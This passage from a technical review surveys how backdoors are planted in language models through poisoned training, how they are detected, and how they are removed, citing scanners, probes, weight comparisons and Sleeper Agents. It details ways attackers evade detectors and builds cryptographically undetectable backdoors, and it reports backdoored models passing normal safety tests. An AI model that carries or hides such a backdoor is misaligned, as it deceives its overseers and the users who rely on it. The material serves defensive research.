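Seddik and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know when training will end. An attacker who knew could wait and poison the last few steps, leaving honest trainers no time to undo the damage. The backdoor in their simulation needed only two steps, and auditing at a 10% rate would catch it less than a fifth of the time. Open runs often publish their schedules. Covenant-72B's public code gave the round at which its final phase would begin, so a coordinator there would have had to hide or randomize the ending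 to meet this assumption.

The penalties must also stay with the attacker, but in a permissionless run a trainer with a ruined reputation can open a new account. The scheme is better suited to a whitelisted run, where exclusion is permanent and a large share of malicious trainers is unlikely. Even there, someone would need to test it on a language model with a durable backdoor before a coordinator relied on it.

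### Correct work on poisoned text

These methods all check whether a result came from the assigned data and program, but none checks whether the data is clean. Suppose the coordinator's official shards contain 250 poisoned web pages. In Verde, two honest contributors would return identical weights with the same backdoor, so the referee would have nothing to settle. A zero-knowledge proof of the training would be valid, and random audits would find no errors. The memorization test would confirm that the model had learned from the assigned text, including the poison.

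Proof of correct computation would still help an auditor who later discovered the trigger. If the proof covered the whole run, the auditor could rule out that a contributor had secretly added the poison.

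## Searching a finished model for a backdoor

If every contributor did the assigned work correctly but some of the text was poisoned, an auditor may have to look for the backdoor in the finished model. The auditor doesn't know the trigger or the hidden behavior, and may not have the weights. People testing a commercial chatbot usually have only *query access*, which means they can send inputs and read the answers.

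Ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes experiments on six open models of 1 to 70 billion weights, with backdoors planted to make them answer harmful requests or change the tone of their answers. On three standard benchmarks, most scores stayed close to those of models fine-tuned on clean data. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, scores shifted by between −7.5 and +10 points, but an auditor could not have interpreted such a shift without a clean copy for comparison. Most of the models also refused harmful requests as usual when the trigger was absent, so they would have passed a normal safety test.

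The trigger may be something other than a word. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists triggers based on punctuation, grammar, writing style and a series of messages. Harmless features can also look like backdoors. For example, a model that switches to Spanish after a two-word instruction is responding to something much like a trigger. The LessWrong researchers conclude that an auditor has to know which harmful behavior to look for. That seems slightly too strong, because some changes would look suspicious even to someone who hadn't predicted them. But an auditor who flagged every unusual response would get a lot of false alarms.

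### Reconstructing the trigger

*Neural Cleanse*, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019 for image classifiers, tries to work out the trigger from the model's responses. For each category $y$, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model put any image in that category:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \text{loss}\big(f((1-m)\,x + m\,p),\ y\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is a clean image, $p$ is the pattern on the patch, and $m$ marks the pixels it covers. A larger $\lambda$ makes the search favor smaller patches. Suppose nine of ten categories need patches of 80 to 120 pixels, but the tenth needs only 15. The tenth category is suspicious because a backdoor can make the model choose a category in response to a small patch.

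This works much less well on language models. A classifier with ten categories needs only ten searches, but a language model can write almost anything, so there is no short list of outputs to search for. The search also works by adjusting pixels gradually, and one word can't be gradually changed into another. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a public competition in which gradient-based searches recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly as many as a method that sampled random sentences.

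A search can also find text that triggers the unwanted behavior but isn't the planted trigger. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* gave an optimizer the behavior to produce, and it found text that got past the models' safety training but never found the planted trigger. When thousands of single tokens were tested one at a time, the planted trigger often worked well, but so did many others, because the poisoning had made the models easier to manipulate in general. The paper's best method measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights responsible for refusals, and it recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

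TrojAI, a program run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, worked on these problems from 2020. Its teams built detectors, and independent evaluators tested them on models the teams had not seen. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) judge that trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew, although it needs a lot of computing. Statistical analysis of the weights was faster and worked best on small models when the teams had reference models for comparison, but it worked much worse on large models. Detectors built for images often failed on language.

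The program also found "natural" Trojans, weaknesses that nobody planted. A classifier might learn to recognize cows by the grass around them, and an attacker could exploit that just like a planted trigger. A detector that flags such a model has found a real flaw, but not evidence of poisoning. Reese and colleagues consider detecting backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem, because these models accept too many possible inputs for traditional methods to search.

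### Microsoft's scanner

Less than two weeks after the date on the TrojAI report, Microsoft released a scanner that avoids searching the whole vocabulary. It relies on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorize the examples used to poison them (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*). The scanner works in four steps.

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a conversation and lets the model continue the text. It does this with 510 different generation settings, and the results often include poisoned examples.
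2. It looks for strings that recur in these results, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It puts fragments of these strings in front of ordinary prompts, scores the model's reaction and keeps the ten fragments with the best scores.
4. It checks whether any of the ten substantially changes the model's answers.

The third step combines three signs of a trigger. First, the trigger's tokens draw mostly on one another, and the rest of the prompt draws little on them, as measured by *attention*, the calculation that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. Second, the trigger makes the model's output more predictable, which lowers its *entropy*, a measure of unpredictability. Four equally likely next tokens have an entropy of 2 bits, but if one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.24 bits. Third, the trigger makes the model's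 normal answer much less likely.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves.

| Model | Hidden behavior | Backdoored versions | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | Repeating a fixed sentence | 6 | 5 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | Repeating a fixed sentence | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini, about 4 billion | Repeating a fixed sentence | 12 | 12 |
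| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Repeating a fixed sentence | 12 | 10 |
| Three other models, 7 to 14 billion | Repeating a fixed sentence | 5 | 5 |
| Phi-4-mini, about 4 billion | Writing insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Writing insecure code | 3 | 2 |

It found 36 of the 41 fixed-sentence backdoors and five of the six that produced insecure code, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also did better than two earlier detectors on every model family in the comparison.

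For the insecure-code backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the scanner prompts from the data they had used to test the poisoned models, and checked the answers with a program that finds security flaws. An auditor who didn't know what the backdoor did might not have chosen those prompts or that program.

The poison was also unusually easy to memorize. In the fixed-sentence experiments, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples were poisoned, and all of them were conversations. In the 250-document study, Souly and colleagues hid the poison among billions of tokens of ordinary text. A model might memorize such documents less well, and the marker for a user's turn might not prompt it to reproduce them. The scanner's results are therefore weak evidence about poison that entered a model like Covenant-72B during its main training.

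An outside experiment suggests that the scanner could also miss backdoors with no fixed trigger phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about a fictional series. When the researchers let the model write 512 short texts freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and even that text would not have triggered it. They did not run the full scanner, but because it looks for repeated strings, it would have had little to analyze.

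Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often work as well as the whole, so the scanner doesn't need to recover the exact phrase. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. They note that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, but they did not test the scanner against attackers who tried to evade it. Microsoft adds that the scanner needs access to the weights and may miss some other types of backdoor, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their own models.

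### Ten poisoned models among 10,000

Suppose a model hub scans 10,000 models, of which 10 are poisoned. The scanner detects 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. It will flag 9 poisoned models and about 100 clean ones, so only about 8% of the flagged models contain a backdoor. The table shows how much that percentage depends on the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Poisoned models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of flagged models that are poisoned |
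|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 | About 2,000 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 9 | About 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | About 10 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 9 | About 1 | 90% |

The scan raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. Microsoft would have to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

If a scanner returns a candidate trigger, a reviewer can test it, which makes false alarms easier to resolve. Testing would quickly clear many of the 100 clean models, but it would not settle cases where the candidate exposes a natural weakness.

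A positive result is more likely to be correct when the auditor already has a reason for suspicion. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model from a permissionless run contains a backdoor. With the same 90% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate, a positive result raises that chance to 91%, and a negative one lowers it to about 1%. The 1% figure holds only if the scanner catches 90% of the kind of backdoor an attacker would have used on that run.

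### Probes of internal activations

An auditor with the weights can record a model's activations and train a probe to give suspicious inputs high scores, much as Safe-FedLLM's probe did with malicious updates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave, with an *AUROC* above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a random triggered input scores higher than a random normal one, so guessing would give 50%. Some of the probes scored above 99% after training on general examples that contained no information about the trigger.

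A probe can detect the backdoor only when the trigger is in the input. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar limit in backdoored versions of BERT, an older language model, whose attention concentrated on the trigger when it was present but looked normal on clean text. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger therefore can't use a probe to find it. The operator of a coding agent could still run a probe continuously and stop the agent before it carried out a suspicious command.

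Even with the trigger present, a probe can miss a backdoor if it is trained to detect the wrong feature. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining that makes it switch from English to French when it reads a Latin phrase. Probes trained to recognize languages still classified the triggered activations as English through the middle and later layers, so an auditor checking those layers for French would have found none.

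Using refusals as a warning sign is just as hard. In four of the six models in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, the internal signal associated with refusing was almost equally strong with and without a backdoor. Attackers can also train a model to disguise its activations. Khilar cites evidence that this can make the model worse at ordinary tasks, which would give attackers a reason not to do it.

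### Comparing a model with a trusted checkpoint

Khilar developed a test that compares a suspect model's weights with those of a trusted base model, without running the suspect model. The test measures how strongly the changes in the early layers affect the processing of each token in the vocabulary. If fine-tuning trained the model to respond to a trigger, the trigger's tokens should stand out.

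The raw scores are almost useless, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the model is learning. When Khilar ranked all the tokens for two unrelated clean models, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. The test therefore compares each token's score $s_t$ with its mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ across several clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model:

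$$z_t = \frac{s_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Suppose a common token scores 9.0 in the suspect model, and clean models average 8.8 for it with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its $z_t$ is 1, which is unremarkable. If a token from the trigger scores 3.0, and clean models average 1.0 for it with a standard deviation of 0.25, its $z_t$ is 8. Ranking by $z_t$ therefore puts the trigger token first, even though its raw score is lower.

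Khilar tested this on two models of about 360 million weights, using a backdoor that made them agree with a user's wrong answer. The test succeeded only if its top candidate was one of the trigger's tokens.

| What the attacker did | Triggers recovered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoned fine-tuning | 14 of 14 |
| Left the layers that the test reads unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Also retrained those layers on clean data as camouflage | 10 of 12 |
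| Left more layers unchanged and filled them with unrelated changes | 0 of 16 |
| Penalized a high test score during the poisoned training | 0 of 8 |

The last two attacks defeated the test completely. When the unrelated changes were random noise, the backdoor still worked every time in all eight models. The penalty did not affect the backdoor or normal accuracy. Khilar built the attacks specifically to break the test, so these results suggest that the perfect score in the first row is weak evidence of how the test would perform against an attacker who has read the paper.

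The test flagged none of the six clean models, but six is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. The method also may not work on models much larger than a billion weights. Khilar cites another weights-only detector, for poisoned adapters, whose AUROC fell from 100% on models of 1.5 billion weights to 65% on models of 7 billion.

For a decentralized model, the harder problem is finding a checkpoint to trust. An auditor could compare Covenant-72B-Chat with the last checkpoint before fine-tuning. That might expose something added during the offline fine-tuning, but a backdoor from the open run would be in both models, so the comparison would not reveal it. The random weights from the start of the run are free of poison, but comparing the final model with them would mix the backdoor with everything else the model had learned.

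### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Khilar's attackers beat one test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that some backdoors can defeat every efficient test, provided certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

Their most general result concerns auditors who can only query the model. Suppose a bank buys a model that approves or rejects loans. The seller has added a component that approves any application with a valid digital signature hidden in details such as the last digits of some numbers. The seller can sign any application with a secret key. An auditor would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the altered model differs from the original, and forgery is assumed to be practically impossible. The method works for any model, but an auditor with the weights might find the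 component that checks signatures.

Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that stay hidden from an auditor who has the weights, but only for much narrower types of model. One is based on *random Fourier features*, a method that transforms the data with random numbers and trains a final layer on the result. The attacker draws these numbers from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which cryptographers also believe to be hard. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) stresses that this result applies to very specific training methods, not to deep learning in general. Khilar cites later proofs that extend the idea to pretrained image models and some deeper networks.

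The theorem shows that a skilled attacker with enough control could build an undetectable backdoor, but it doesn't show that every backdoor is undetectable. Someone who plants text on web pages cannot choose a model's random numbers or write its weights directly. A contributor to a shared run has more control, but averaging and later training would probably disturb a construction that depends on exact values. A party that controls the final file, such as the coordinator or someone who re-uploads a model, could use these methods much more easily.

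Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that poisoned data alone cannot create this kind of secrecy. The attacker supplies examples labeled by a rule that decides which inputs are triggers. Because the trained model then responds correctly to new triggers, the training process must have learned the rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of labeled examples could run the same process and learn the rule too. If the rule were too hard for any efficient program to learn, the poisoned training would have failed.

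Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fit this argument. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the trigger depended on a simple secret, but both stayed at chance when the secret was cryptographically hard.

This is of limited help to an auditor because the defender needs labeled examples of triggered inputs. Kaneko suggests that these could come from adversarial testing or from analysis after an attack, but someone examining a model for the first time usually has none. The argument also excludes attackers who edit weights or design their training examples around the secret in other ways. Khilar's results show that an attacker can evade a particular detector without cryptography.

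### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An auditor could skip detection and treat every model as if it had a backdoor. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan proved that this can work even on undetectable backdoors if the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern. Suppose the correct answer is always $3x$, but a backdoor makes the model answer 100 when $x = 7$. For any function of this form,

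$$f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r)$$

The user picks a random number $r$, say 12, and runs the model on 19 and 12 instead of 7. The model returns 57 and 36, and the difference is 21, the correct answer for 7. The attacker can't predict $r$, so the model would have to be wrong on many inputs to spoil the result, and ordinary testing would expose that. The user can also repeat the calculation with other random numbers. Good answers from a language model have no such simple pattern, so this proof doesn't apply directly to a chatbot.

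Developers have mostly tried to remove backdoors from language models by training them further. The best-known warning against relying on this is *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and insecure code when it gave a later one. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that such a trigger can look entirely harmless. Fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that produce bad behavior and train the model to respond properly to them. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect.

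Zhou and colleagues report, however, that ordinary fine-tuning easily erases some simple backdoors. They also describe an attack that survives better because it poisons the lower layers, which fine-tuning changes less than the upper ones. Clean training had little effect on the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining. The one that Ersoy and colleagues planted in a split model survived clean training in weakened form when they had added it gradually.

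Developers can also delete parts of the model. *Fine-Pruning*, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2018, removes neurons that stay inactive on clean data and then fine-tunes what is left. It assumes that the neurons a backdoor uses do little else. That assumption would fit the Lazarus attack, in which Microsoft altered fewer than ten rarely active neurons. In a language model, though, a rarely active neuron may also hold knowledge about an uncommon subject, and a backdoor may be spread over many neurons. When Khilar restored every weight that the test had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so it evidently did not depend on the weights that revealed the trigger.

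*Targeted latent adversarial training* is more promising. During training, developers alter the model's activations to provoke a chosen bad behavior, then train the model to behave well anyway. The altered activations stand in for the trigger, so the developers don't need to know it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites tests in which this method helped remove backdoors more effectively, and treats the results as a qualification to *Sleeper Agents*. The developers still have to guess what kind of behavior to provoke. Training against harmful answers might leave in place a backdoor that makes the model recommend one company's products.

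Reese and colleagues conclude that current methods can reduce the threat but cannot guarantee that the model is clean. A defender who knows the trigger can at least measure how often it works before and after treatment, and should also test variations, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger can be enough to activate a backdoor. Without the trigger, a defender can't tell from a clean scan after treatment whether the training removed the backdoor or only made it harder to find.
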